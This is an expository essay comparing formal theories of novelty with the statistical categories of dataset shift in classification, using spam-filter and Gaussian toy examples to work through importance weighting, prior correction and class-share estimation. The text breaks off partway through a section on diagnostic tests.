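# Formal theories of novelty and the categories of dataset shift: a comparison

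## The two vocabularies and the question between them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Its developers train it on examples with known classes and then deploy it on unlabelled inputs. Textbook methods assume that training and deployment inputs come from the same probability distribution, but the distributions often differ because populations change, instruments wear out, and people who dislike the classifier's decisions learn to get around it. Two literatures describe this situation. Work on *dataset shift* compares the distribution of the data in training with the distribution in deployment. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) presents *formal novelty theory* as a common language for artificial agents. This theory compares single states of the world with the states that a system has met so far.

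*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) opens its preface with the example of a team that spends a few years building a spam filter. By the time the filter goes into service, the types of spam may have changed. Someone who works on dataset shift will ask which probabilities have changed, for example whether spam is now a larger share of all mail, or whether words that used to mark spam now appear in ordinary messages. Someone who works with novelty theory will pick out one message and ask whether the scheme behind it is unlike every earlier scheme, whether that difference is preserved in the features that reach the filter, and whether the filter flags the message as unfamiliar or assigns it to a class it already has.

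### Dataset shift and its categories

Write $x$ for the input (statisticians say "covariates") and $y$ for the class label. For the spam filter, $x$ might be the word counts of a message and $y$ either "spam" or "legitimate". The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination of input and label, and the product rule of probability splits it in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

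Here $P(x)$ is the distribution of inputs, $P(y)$ the frequency of each class, $P(y \mid x)$ the probability of a label given an input, and $P(x \mid y)$ the distribution of inputs within a class. Both factorisations hold for every joint distribution, so algebra alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, choose how to factor the joint distribution according to the direction of causation. They write it as $P(y \mid x)P(x)$ when the inputs cause the label, as in credit card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. When the label causes the inputs, as when a disease produces symptoms, they write it as $P(x \mid y)P(y)$. Each factor then represents a part of the process that could change without the other changing.

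They define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions of the training and test data, $P_{tr}(x,y) \neq P_{tst}(x,y)$, where the test data come from the environment in which the classifier will work. They sort the cases by which factor of the joint distribution changes.

| Category | Causal direction | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | inputs cause labels | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ |
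| Prior probability shift | labels cause inputs | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ |
| Concept shift | inputs cause labels | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ |
| Concept shift | labels cause inputs | $P(x \mid y)$ | $P(y)$ |
| Remaining shifts | inputs cause labels | $P(y \mid x)$ and $P(x)$ | neither factor |
| Remaining shifts | labels cause inputs | $P(x \mid y)$ and $P(y)$ | neither factor |

Covariate shift can do harm even though the rule that links input to label stays the same, as their numerical example suggests. The example has a single input $x_0$. In training, its distribution has two Gaussian humps of variance 0.5, centered at −2 and 2; in deployment, the humps are centered at −1 and 1. In both settings the probability of class 1 is $1/(1+\exp(-x_0/0.2))$. At $x_0 = 0$ that probability is exactly one half, so no classifier can predict the label there better than chance. Inputs at zero are about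 twenty times as dense in deployment as in training (a factor of $e^{3}$), so even a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would make more mistakes in deployment.

Spam filtering, where the sender's purpose shapes the words, shows why covariate shift is restricted to problems in which inputs cause labels. Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that the word "invoice" appears in 20% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. A message with that word is then spam with probability 0.8. If spam falls to a fifth of all mail while the wording of both kinds stays the same, the probability drops to 0.5. The only causal change is that spammers send less, but both factors in $P(y \mid x)P(x)$ have changed, so a simple prior probability shift looks like one of the hardest cases in the table. In the first chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey makes the general point that if the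 true process does not run from $x$ to $y$, a change in one of the causes will change $P(y \mid x)$ too, and a model of $P(y \mid x)$ that worked well before the change stops being valid.

Concept shift occurs when the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the marginal distribution of the cause does not. For example, if legitimate shops begin to write like spammers while the share of spam stays the same, $P(x \mid y)$ changes and $P(y)$ does not. Most earlier writers called this "concept drift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues renamed it to match the other terms and rated it the hardest type of shift that anyone had tackled. They thought shifts in which both factors change were rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". That was a judgement on the methods of 2012, but it explains why so little of the literature on dataset shift covers them.

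They also distinguish these categories from their causes. One cause is sample selection bias, where the way people gather or label the data favours some examples over others. Another is an environment that differs from place to place or over time. Spam filtering is an awkward case because an adversary trying to evade the filter can cause any of the shifts. Sample selection bias comes with a condition on *support*, the set of values to which a distribution gives positive probability or density. Any input that can occur in training must also be able to occur in deployment. Covariate shift has no such condition, so its definition still applies when deployment brings inputs that had zero density in training, provided that $P(y \mid x)$ is the same for them. But the training distribution does not determine $P(y \mid x)$ for those inputs, so the equality is an assumption about the causal process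 that no amount of training data can test directly.

The vocabulary is fairly young. "Covariate shift" goes back to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira, and "dataset shift" comes from the 2009 book, which grew out of a workshop at the 2006 Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Before that, and for some time after, researchers wrote about "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points". Moreno-Torres and colleagues even found a published definition of covariate shift in which $P(y \mid x)$ changes, the reverse of the usual meaning. They called the state of the terminology "a disservice to the field" and wrote their paper to fix it. However, their concluding remarks restate prior probability shift as a change in $P(y)$ with $P(y \mid x)$ held fixed, which contradicts their earlier definition. This is presumably a slip, though the same formula has appeared again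 since.

### The same terms in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have kept the categories but mostly dropped the causal conditions. "Label shift" has become the usual name for prior probability shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models, uses it for a change in $P(y)$ with $P(x \mid y)$ constant, and so does *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which deals with software that tracks what students know. Neither definition limits the category to problems in which labels cause inputs. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) keeps the causal reading and associates label shift with "anti-causal" problems, in which the response causes the covariates. Its example is an infection that becomes less common because of prevention but looks the same as before in those who catch it.

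*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* lists "conditional shift" and "concept drift" as synonyms for concept shift. A more troublesome difference is whether the definition requires the marginal input distribution to stay the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* and *Survival analysis under label shift* both include this condition. The foundation-model survey requires only that $P(y \mid x)$ change, as does Zhao's (2026) monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence*. Under this looser definition, the categories overlap. In the invoice example, a change in class frequencies alone lowered $P(y \mid x)$ from 0.8 to 0.5, so that change counts as both a label shift and a concept shift.

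*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), on traffic signal control, repeats the formula from the 2012 concluding remarks, defining label shift as a change in $P(y)$ with $P(y \mid x)$ fixed. Label shift in this sense is a special case of covariate shift. The frequency of a class is the average of $P(y \mid x)$ over all inputs, so if $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed, $P(y)$ can change only if $P(x)$ changes. The infection example does not fit this definition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the standard definition of label shift in its text, but its illustration uses the term more broadly, showing a new class added to two old ones.

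Theoretical work has moved from naming shifts to measuring them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims to bound a model's error in the target domain (deployment) using its error in the source domain (training) and a measure of the distance between the two domains. Earlier bounds often assumed a labelling function $y = f(x)$, which gives each input exactly one correct label. The 2026 theory instead lets each input's label follow a probability distribution, which allows for noisy labels and for hidden factors that influence both input and label.

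Zhao calls the names of the shifts "diagnostic language, not guarantees", which seems right. He considers the most common mistake to be naming a shift without checking whether the part that is supposed to stay stable does. Calling something a covariate shift means claiming that $P(y \mid x)$ has not changed, and establishing that requires labels from deployment or an argument about causes.

### The framework of Boult and colleagues

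Boult and colleagues start from questions that the shift categories do not obviously settle. If the world changes noticeably but the agent performs its task as well as before, has the agent met a novelty? What if a change hurts performance but the agent cannot perceive it directly? If the world stays the same but a random sensor error puts the agent into an unexpected state, is that novel? They describe the world, the agent's view of it and the agent's own state separately, then define novelty for each.

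The *world space* $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of possible world states, each a list of $d'$ real numbers. It can be limited to the region relevant to the task or to a finite set of items. For the spam filter, a world state $w_t$ could include the message's sender, purpose, route and exact content.

The agent receives an observation $x_t = \mathcal{P}(w_t)$ rather than $w_t$ itself. The *perceptual operator* $\mathcal{P}$ maps world states into an *observation space* $\mathcal{O}$ of dimension $d \le d'$. It includes the sensors and any processing between them and the agent, all of which counts as external to the agent. For the filter, it is the mail server plus the code that strips attachments and counts words. If the operator uses only part of a world state, states that differ only in the rest produce identical observations. The operator may change over time as hardware and preprocessing change.

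The agent has an internal state $s_t$ in a space $\mathcal{S}$. A *state recognition function* $f_t$ takes the new observation and the current state and returns a new state and an action. For a plain classifier, the action is to report a result. The agent identifies the world as novel when it enters a state in a designated set $\mathcal{N}$. This set may be empty, as it is for a filter that can answer only "spam" or "legitimate" and so has no state for messages unlike any it has seen before.

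The *experience record* $E_t = \{w_1, \dots, w_t\}$, which Boult and colleagues call the experience tensor, represents history. It contains world states, including everything the perceptual operator discarded, and it is external to the agent and independent of what the agent remembers. In general, only an oracle, an idealised observer with access to the truth, could consult it in full.

Two *dissimilarity functions* can be used to compare a new state with the record. $\mathcal{D}_w$ compares two world states directly, while $\mathcal{D}_o$ first passes them through the perceptual operator. Each returns a non-negative number that depends on the task, so two different states may have dissimilarity zero if the task gives no reason to treat them differently. The term "dissimilarity" is deliberately broad, covering true distances, statistical measures and functions built on a hierarchy of concepts.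 The function need not obey the rules of a metric, since human judgements of similarity do not. A threshold $\delta$ sets how much dissimilarity the task can tolerate before a state counts as different.

With these parts the definitions are short. A world state $\check{w}$ is a *world novelty* at time $t$ if even the closest state on record is too far from it:

$$\min_{w \in E_t} \mathcal{D}_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$$

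It is an *observation novelty* if the same holds after perception:

$$\min_{w \in E_t} \mathcal{D}_o(w, \check{w}) > \delta_o$$

And the observation $x = \mathcal{P}(\check{w})$ is an *agent novelty* if

$$f_t(x) = \mathcal{N}$$

This last formula is shorthand, because $f_t$ strictly returns a state and an action, while $\mathcal{N}$ is a set of states. It means that the agent either cannot map the observation to any of its internal states or maps it to a state reserved for novel inputs. There is no agent novelty when the agent makes a confident mistake, such as when the filter classifies a new kind of fraud as "legitimate", even if the world has changed.

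A scene that has not changed can become an observation novelty because the operator depends on time. The new state passes through the current operator, whereas the recorded observations may have come from an earlier version of it. Boult and colleagues give the example of a transmission glitch that corrupts the picture of a static scene the agent has viewed before. The types of novelty can occur separately or together, and the framework has names for the combinations.

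None of this says whether the novelty does any harm. For that the framework has *regret*, the loss of the action taken minus the loss of the best action:

$$\mathcal{R}(w_t, a_t) = \ell(w_t, a_t) - \ell(w_t, a_t^{*})$$

If the filter loses one point for each message in the wrong folder, its regret is one for every avoidable error and zero otherwise. A new kind of spam that still lands in the spam folder is therefore a world novelty with no regret. The world, the observations and the agent each have a separate regret function. World regret uses the full truth, so only an oracle can compute it. Observation regret is measured against the best that anyone could do with the observed data, and a poor agent may have more regret than that. An agent's own estimate of its regret is an approximation at best, because the best decision on limited data can still turn out badly, and the agent may have regret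 for a choice it had no reason to make differently.

This is a template more than a theory, as the plural "theories" in the title reflects. Choosing the spaces, dissimilarity functions, thresholds and other elements specifies one theory of novelty for one task, and any task has infinitely many such theories. Boult and colleagues call the theories *implicit*, in the sense that an equation $f(x,y)=0$ defines a curve without giving a procedure for drawing it. One can test whether a state is novel without having a way to generate novelties. They argue that a generative theory must be incomplete, because the worlds and transformations it can produce together form a closed world.

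Because the definitions are so general, they can't be applied until somebody chooses $\mathcal{D}$ and $\delta$. Two researchers with different choices can disagree about the same message, and the framework provides no way to decide between them except by requiring that the choice suit the task. Dataset shift requires no such choice, because any difference between the two joint distributions counts, however small or irrelevant to anyone's purposes.

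### Open-set recognition and SAIL-ON

The framework comes partly from computer vision. Ordinary classifiers rely on the closed-world assumption that every class seen in deployment also appeared in training. Open-set recognition drops this assumption and requires a system to classify inputs from the classes it knows and reject inputs that belong to none of them. Terrance Boult and Walter Scheirer, who both worked on the framework, had helped found that field with *Toward open set recognition* in 2013. Boult and Abhijit Bendale followed in 2015 with *Towards Open World Recognition*, in which the system must also learn the new classes. The framework's concept of agent novelty reflects this origin, since it is close to a general form of rejection in which the agent reports that an input matches nothing it has.

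The other root is a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty, or SAIL-ON. DARPA and the Army Research Office sponsored the work on the framework. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), who built a Monopoly simulator for the programme's evaluations, describe SAIL-ON in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. An agent in the programme had to start reacting as soon as a novelty appeared, without going offline to retrain or waiting to observe many instances. The teams that built the agents worked separately from the team that changed the game, so that nobody could prepare an agent for a particular novelty.

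DARPA's original announcement of the programme, as quoted by Kejriwal and Thomas, defines novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about an agent's model of ...", where the world includes other agents, the environment and the interactions between them. Kejriwal and Thomas consider this a good definition but a very broad one, and the participants narrowed it by agreeing on categories: a changed attribute of a familiar object, a previously unseen class of objects, and a change in how the system represents things. A group of researchers working across several such domains understandably wanted something more exact.

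DARPA's SAIL-ON wording ties novelty to the agent's model, whereas the formal definition of world novelty ties it to the experience record, which the agent need not share or remember. A situation can therefore be novel under one definition and not the other. Suppose an agent assumes that an opponent never bluffs, and the opponent bluffs every evening. Under DARPA's wording, the situation stays novel for as long as the agent keeps that assumption. Under the formal definition, it stops being a world novelty after the first evening, because a state just like it is now on record. The agent's failure to learn then has to show up as regret or in the recognition function.

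The AAAI conference published the framework in May 2021 as *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in its "Blue Sky" track for speculative ideas. Boult and Scheirer later edited a book, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2024), with chapters that apply the framework to domains including image classification, handwriting, captions and Monopoly. Some researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward by trial and error, have adopted its vocabulary. For example, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) still uses the category of world novelties.

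### Missing, contained or renamed

So there are two vocabularies for changed conditions, and researchers have given three incompatible accounts of how they relate.

One view is that novelty is missing from the shift categories. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) lists the 2012 definitions of shift and adds that instances of unknown classes are "not explicitly included" in them. Kejriwal and Thomas lean toward the same view. They contrast distributional novelty with structural novelty, such as a new rule in a board game, and doubt that a purely quantitative framework can do much with the few, discrete observations available in the structural case.

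Others hold that novelty contains shift. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, a test environment for reinforcement learning, call adaptation to novelty a superset of domain adaptation because it also covers changes in how the environment works. A remark by Boult and colleagues also supports this view. If a description of the world includes distributional information, such as the probabilities of items, then a change in those parameters can be a world novelty even though no new object has appeared. Their definition can in effect be read in two ways. On a *state-level reading*, one judges a single state against the experience record. On a *distribution-level reading*, the parameters of a whole distribution count as part of the world state, and one judges the distribution. On this second reading, a dataset shift large enough to pass the threshold can count as a novelty, though the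 theory then relies on distributions taken from the vocabulary of dataset shift.

One view is that novelty is just another name for dataset shift. According to *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023), the standard approach to detection treats novelty as a distribution shift, either in the observations or in the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and sets a threshold above which the shift counts as novel. If novelty were no more than this, formal novelty theory would add only a threshold and a new word. It is easier to accept that novelty is shift under that paper's definition of novelty, which covers only permanent changes and excludes one-off sensor errors. Boult and colleagues, however, count a transmission glitch as an observation novelty, and it is much less clear that a single event like this is a change of distribution.

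To decide among these, we can check whether one vocabulary distinguishes two situations that the other cannot. If two situations share the same training distribution and the same deployment distribution, but the novelty definitions classify them differently, then novelty theory captures something that a comparison of distributions leaves out. If the distributions differ but the novelty definitions classify the situations the same way, novelty theory misses a distinction that the comparison makes. If both vocabularies separate exactly the same cases, one is a relabelling of the other, even if their formulas look different.

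One candidate comes from the spam filter. Suppose the distribution of mail stays exactly as it was in training, and a message arrives that is unlike anything on record. This can happen because a finite record never contains everything a varied distribution can produce. The next message is routine. No shift has taken place, so no shift category applies to either message, yet on the state-level reading the first is novel and the second is not. A statistician may answer that the strange message has a low density under $P_{tr}(x)$, and that densities belong to the distributional vocabulary even if the shift categories never mention single inputs. That is a fair reply, but an input's density does not determine its distance from the record. Under a uniform distribution, all inputs have the same density, and some of them will still lie far from every input recorded so far.

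The test also needs the same variables on both sides. If $x$ means only the word counts that the filter receives, no distribution over $x$ and $y$ can separate two schemes that produce identical counts and labels, while $\mathcal{D}_w$ can. Adding the scheme to the distribution as another variable removes this advantage. Similarly, the distribution-level reading moves class frequencies into the world state, which lets the novelty vocabulary describe changes in them. With enough additions, either vocabulary can describe nearly anything, so a comparison has to fix in advance what counts as $x$, $y$ and $w$.

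## Two known classes whose frequencies or boundary change

Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate their categories with toy problems that have one numerical input, $x$, and two classes, $y = 0$ and $y = 1$. Both classes occur in training and in deployment, and the instrument that measures the input works the same way throughout. Such problems are typical of dataset shift. For now, let the world state $w$ be $x$ itself, so the perceptual operator discards nothing and world novelty and observation novelty coincide.

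In the covariate shift example described earlier, two Gaussian clusters of inputs move from ±2 to ±1 under a fixed label rule. The other two examples start from the same clusters. Under prior probability shift, each cluster is one class, and the share of class 1 rises from 50% to 70% while the clusters stay in place. Under concept shift, the clusters also do not move, but the label rule changes. Class 1 initially covers nearly everything above zero, then only a band around zero, with class 0 on both sides. An input of 3 therefore changes from almost certainly class 1 to almost certainly class 0.

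### Single inputs against the record

The state-level reading needs a record, a dissimilarity function and a threshold. Suppose the record holds 10,000 training inputs, dissimilarity is the distance between two numbers, and the threshold is 0.1. An input is then novel if no recorded input lies within 0.1 of it.

When the clusters move inward, many deployment inputs fall near zero, the emptiest place between the old clusters. Even there, an input has on average about 21 recorded inputs within 0.1 of it, so the chance that it has none is negligible. An input has an appreciable chance of being novel only in the outer tails, where recorded inputs are sparse, and the moved clusters rarely reach that far. About two in 10,000 fresh inputs from the training distribution would count as novel, compared with fewer than one in a million from deployment. The shift makes novel inputs rarer, although the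 error of the best possible classifier rises from about 0.5% to 6.2%.

When class shares change, inputs come from the same two clusters in different proportions. The clusters are mirror images and the record covers them equally well, so about two in 10,000 inputs are novel whether the mix is 50/50, 70/30 or 99/1. When the label rule changes, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so the rate of novel inputs does too.

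The change of rule goes undetected only because $w$ leaves out the label. If $w$ is the pair $(x,y)$ and the dissimilarity function treats different labels as far apart, the pair of 3 and class 0 is a world novelty, because the training rule gives class 0 a probability of about three in ten million at that input. The classifier still receives only the number 3, which is familiar. Boult and colleagues call a world novelty without an observation novelty *imperceptible*. As with the opponent who bluffs every evening, once the first such pair is on record, later ones are no longer novel, although the old classifier still gets them wrong.

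These results depend on ample data. With only 100 recorded inputs, or with 10,000 and a threshold of 0.001, the expected number of neighbours at zero is about 0.2, and four in five inputs there would count as novel. The same proportion of inputs at zero from the training distribution would also count as novel. Here the state-level reading measures how well the record covers a region, which can be good or poor whether or not anything has shifted. Inputs with many dimensions, such as images, seldom have close neighbours under a plain distance, so the choice of dissimilarity function matters much more for them than for inputs on a line.

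### A whole distribution as the world state

Boult and colleagues leave a way out in their remark that the world representation may include distributional information. They also note that observation novelty, because its definition takes in all experience, permits shifts of distribution. Neither remark comes with a construction, but one is easy to supply. Let a world state be a joint distribution of inputs and labels, and let the record contain just $P_{tr}$. For dissimilarity, take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

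$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\log \frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\right]$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Boult and colleagues explicitly allow information-theoretic measures as dissimilarity functions. Set the threshold to zero, and the condition for world novelty becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{tst}\,\|\,P_{tr}) > 0 \iff P_{tst} \neq P_{tr}$$

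The right-hand side is the definition of dataset shift, so dataset shift is a special case of world novelty. However, the framework defines a world state as a finite list of real numbers, which cannot describe every distribution. It can describe the toy problems, because they are fully specified by the cluster positions, the variance, the class share and the parameters of the label rule.

This construction shows less than it seems to, because it succeeds by using the framework's free choice of functions, which would accommodate nearly anything. For any property of a new world state, we can define dissimilarity as one when the state has the property and zero otherwise, and set the threshold at one half. "Novel" then means "has that property". Even a theory on which exactly the states that occur on Tuesdays are novel would satisfy the formula. Only the informal requirement that dissimilarity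 should suit the task rules it out.

Some consequences of the embedding go beyond notation, though, including the threshold. The KL divergence is about 0.95 for the clusters that moved inward and about 0.08 for the change in class shares from 50/50 to 70/30. With a threshold of 0.5, only the inward move counts as a novelty. Some tolerance is necessary in practice because two real populations are never exactly alike.

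The equivalence holds only while the record contains the training distribution and nothing else. Once the 70/30 distribution is recorded, it is no longer novel, but it remains a dataset shift for as long as the classifier is the one trained on 50/50 data. For example, if a shop's customers change in the same way every December, the third December is as much a dataset shift as the first for a classifier trained in summer, but it is not novel because the record already includes earlier Decembers.

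Under the distribution-level reading, all three toy examples are the same, because the joint distribution changes in each. An engineer needs to know more than that to decide what to do, and the shift categories can help by distinguishing between kinds of change.

### A repair for each category

Under covariate shift, $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in training and deployment, so it cancels from the ratio of the two joint distributions. For any loss $\ell$,

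$$\mathbb{E}_{tst}[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{tr}\left[\frac{P_{tst}(x)}{P_{tr}(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]$$

This method, *importance weighting*, estimates the deployment loss from labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It weights each training example by how common its input is in deployment relative to training. In the toy problem, an example at 0 gets a weight of about 20, one at 2 gets about 0.37, and one at 3 gets 0.05. Developers can use the weights to fit or evaluate a classifier. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe using them in cross-validation, where developers repeatedly hold out part of the training data for testing and multiply each held-out example's loss by its weight. The resulting estimate is nearly unbiased, meaning that its bias vanishes as the sample grows.

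Credit scoring is a case where the weights are easy to estimate. A lender learns whether applicants default only if it approved them, but it keeps every applicant's form. It can train a second classifier on these forms to predict approval, then weight each approved applicant by the inverse of the predicted probability. The method fails for applicants whom the lender always rejects, because their probability of approval is zero and there are no examples to reweight.

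Prior probability shift has a different repair. If $P(x \mid y)$ is constant, Bayes' theorem turns the old class probabilities into new ones:

$$P_{tst}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{tr}(y \mid x)\,P_{tst}(y)/P_{tr}(y)}{\sum_{y'} P_{tr}(y' \mid x)\,P_{tst}(y')/P_{tr}(y')}$$

Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, credits this *prior-correction formula* to Saerens and colleagues and to Elkan. In the invoice example, where spam fell from a half to a fifth of all mail, the formula multiplies the old spam probability, 0.8, by 0.4 and the old non-spam probability, 0.2, by 1.6. Both products are 0.32, so the formula gives the correct probability of spam, 0.5, without retraining the classifier.

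The effect on decisions is easy to see in another example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues. The classes are Gaussian clusters at −1.5 and 1.5 with variance 0.5, and their shares go from 50/50 to 20/80 in favour of class 1. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, gives the general formula for the class probability when two Gaussian classes have equal variance. With these numbers it becomes

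$$P_{tr}(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-6x)}, \qquad P_{tst}(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-6x-\log 4)}$$

The best boundary is the point where each class has probability one half. This point moves from $x = 0$ in training to $x = -\log(4)/6$, or about −0.23, in deployment, which enlarges the region assigned to the more common class. The errors in deployment are as follows.

| Boundary | Error within class 1 | Error within class 0 | Overall error at 80/20 |
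|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncorrected) | 1.70% | 1.70% | 1.70% |
| −0.23 (corrected) | 0.72% | 3.64% | 1.30% |

The uncorrected classifier's error rate remains 1.70% when the shares change, because it errs equally often in both classes. Monitoring only the error rate would therefore not reveal that nearly a quarter of the errors have become avoidable. In the terms of Boult and colleagues, the classifier now has an average regret of 0.4 percentage points, although it receives no more novel inputs than before. However, the corrected boundary doubles the errors within the rarer class, so it is only an improvement if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. For a serious disease they would not be, and one would weight the probabilities by the harm of each mistake before choosing.

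The formula needs the new class shares. Sometimes they come from outside: Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, imagine a country that has statistics on the subtypes of a disease but never measured the diagnostic markers that a classifier uses. Otherwise someone has to estimate the shares from unlabelled inputs, a task that researchers call *quantification*. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe a simple method. Count the inputs that the old classifier assigns to class 1, then correct the count for its known rates of true and false positives:

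$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{share assigned to class 1} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

In the example, the old boundary assigns 79.0% of deployment inputs to class 1. Its true and false positive rates are 98.3% and 1.7%, and correcting for them gives an estimate of 80% for the frequency of class 1. The correction is valid because the two rates depend only on $P(x \mid y)$, which prior probability shift does not change. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) studies the same estimation problem.

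Heiser and colleagues also offer a more modest repair, which makes no assumption about the type of shift and adjusts all predictions so that their average matches the new class shares. For any loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probabilities, they construct a version of the adjustment that is guaranteed to reduce the loss on the deployment data, provided that the shares are exactly right and the average prediction did not already match them. The guarantee covers only the average loss, so the adjusted probability for a particular input may still be far off.

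There is no comparable method for concept shift. After the rule changes in the toy problem, inputs around 3 belong to class 0, but the old labels and the new inputs contain no evidence of this. Someone has to collect new labels or know how the rule changed.

### Does covariate shift move the best boundary?

When both kinds of error are equally bad, the best possible classifier, called the *Bayes classifier*, assigns each input to whichever class is more probable at that input. It depends only on $P(y \mid x)$, so changing how often inputs occur does not move its boundary. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example in which the training inputs form clusters at −1.5 and 1.5, and the right-hand cluster moves to 0.5 in deployment. They say that the optimal boundary moves too, even though $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same, which cannot be right as stated.

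The mistake seems to be the paper's remark that the two Gaussians are the distributions of the two classes. If the Gaussian for class 1 moves from 1.5 to 0.5, the probability of class 1 at $x = 0$ rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes. The boundary does move, to −0.5, and keeping the old one gives an error of about 12.8% where 7.9% is possible. But then $P(x \mid y)$ has changed while $P(y)$ has stayed constant, which the paper's own definitions class as concept shift in a problem where labels cause inputs.

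One reason to reweight under covariate shift is that the set of candidate models may be *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the true rule. Suppose class 1 occupies the interval from 0 to 3 and class 0 everything else, but the developers consider only classifiers with a single cut-off. If most inputs lie between −2 and 2, the best choice is to call everything above 0 class 1. If most lie between 1 and 5, it is better to call everything *below* 3 class 1. The true rule and the Bayes classifier are the same in both settings, and only the best approximation within the set changes. If the training data came from the first setting and the model will be used in the second, importance weighting would lead training to the cut-off at 3, as long as some training inputs lie above 3.

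The other reason is scarce training data. In the original covariate shift example, the labels are uncertain only for inputs near zero. Under 2% of training inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with 22% of deployment inputs. A well-specified model will learn the right rule given enough data, but a training set of a few hundred examples has very few in this region, which matters most in deployment. Heiser and colleagues point out that, in general, covariate shift leaves the true class probabilities unchanged but can still hurt any classifier that does not match them. Reweighting can help here, but it makes the fit depend on a few heavily weighted examples.

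### One set of unlabelled data, two explanations

Choosing the right repair depends on identifying the kind of shift, but the categories overlap more than the table of definitions suggests. González and colleagues give an example that belongs to two of them. Suppose the positive examples are uniformly distributed over one interval and the negative examples over another, disjoint interval, and the class shares then change. $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same, so this is prior probability shift. But every possible input still belongs to the same class with certainty, so $P(y \mid x)$ also stays the same while $P(x)$ changes, which makes it covariate shift too.

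The Gaussian example with shares of 70/30 comes close to this. At $x = 0.5$, the probability of class 1 rises only from 0.982 to 0.992, and few inputs are nearer to the boundary. González and colleagues remove the overlap by requiring $P(x \mid y)$ to change under covariate shift, while Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict each category to one causal direction. Both solutions make the definitions clearer, but neither provides a way to tell from the data which category a shift belongs to.

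Unlabelled deployment data cannot show which of the two shifts has occurred. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, calls the estimation of class shares an ill-posed problem in general, since joint distributions with the same $P(x)$ cannot be told apart from inputs alone. In the example with clusters at −1.5 and 1.5, suppose that 80% of the new inputs come from the right-hand cluster. Under prior probability shift, class 1 makes up 80% of cases, and an input at −0.1 belongs to it with probability 0.69. Under covariate shift, class 1 makes up 78.5% of cases, and the probability at −0.1 is 0.35. Both explanations fit the inputs perfectly, but they lead to different decisions at −0.1.

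The disagreement is small here because the classes hardly overlap. If the clusters were at −0.5 and 0.5, the same unlabelled data would give a share of 80% under one assumption and about 60% under the other. Tasche observes that researchers usually choose between the assumptions by arguing about causes, which brings back the condition that most recent definitions have dropped.

The problem remains in a more general category, *factorizable joint shift*, where the ratio between the deployment and training probabilities of $(x,y)$ is the product of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, confirms for general labels that any such shift amounts to a prior probability shift followed by a covariate shift, so the category includes both as special cases. In a 2022 paper, Tasche had shown that unlabelled data do not determine the two functions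 without further assumptions. Tasche also proves that covariate shift can be lost when developers drop or coarsen features, while prior probability shift always remains.

Quantification methods can fail when they assume the wrong type of shift. González and colleagues tested six of them on several types of simulated shift. Methods that coped well with prior probability shift often failed on the other types, and none was robust to all of them.

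The distribution-level reading does not help distinguish the two explanations. If the world state includes only inputs, both explanations describe the same world state. If it also includes labels, an oracle could tell them apart, but it could also do so by directly comparing $P(y \mid x)$ before and after the change.

### Tests for which factor changed

A small number of deployment labels changes the situation. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, present DetectShift, a set of tests for changes in the joint distribution and in each of $P(x)$, $P(y)$, $P(x \mid y)$ and $P(y \mid x)$. It relies on the fact that the KL divergence splits along either factorisation:

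$$\mathrm{KL}_{X,Y} = \mathrm{KL}_{Y \mid X} + \mathrm{KL}_{X} = \mathrm{KL}_{X \mid Y} + \mathrm{KL}_{Y}$$

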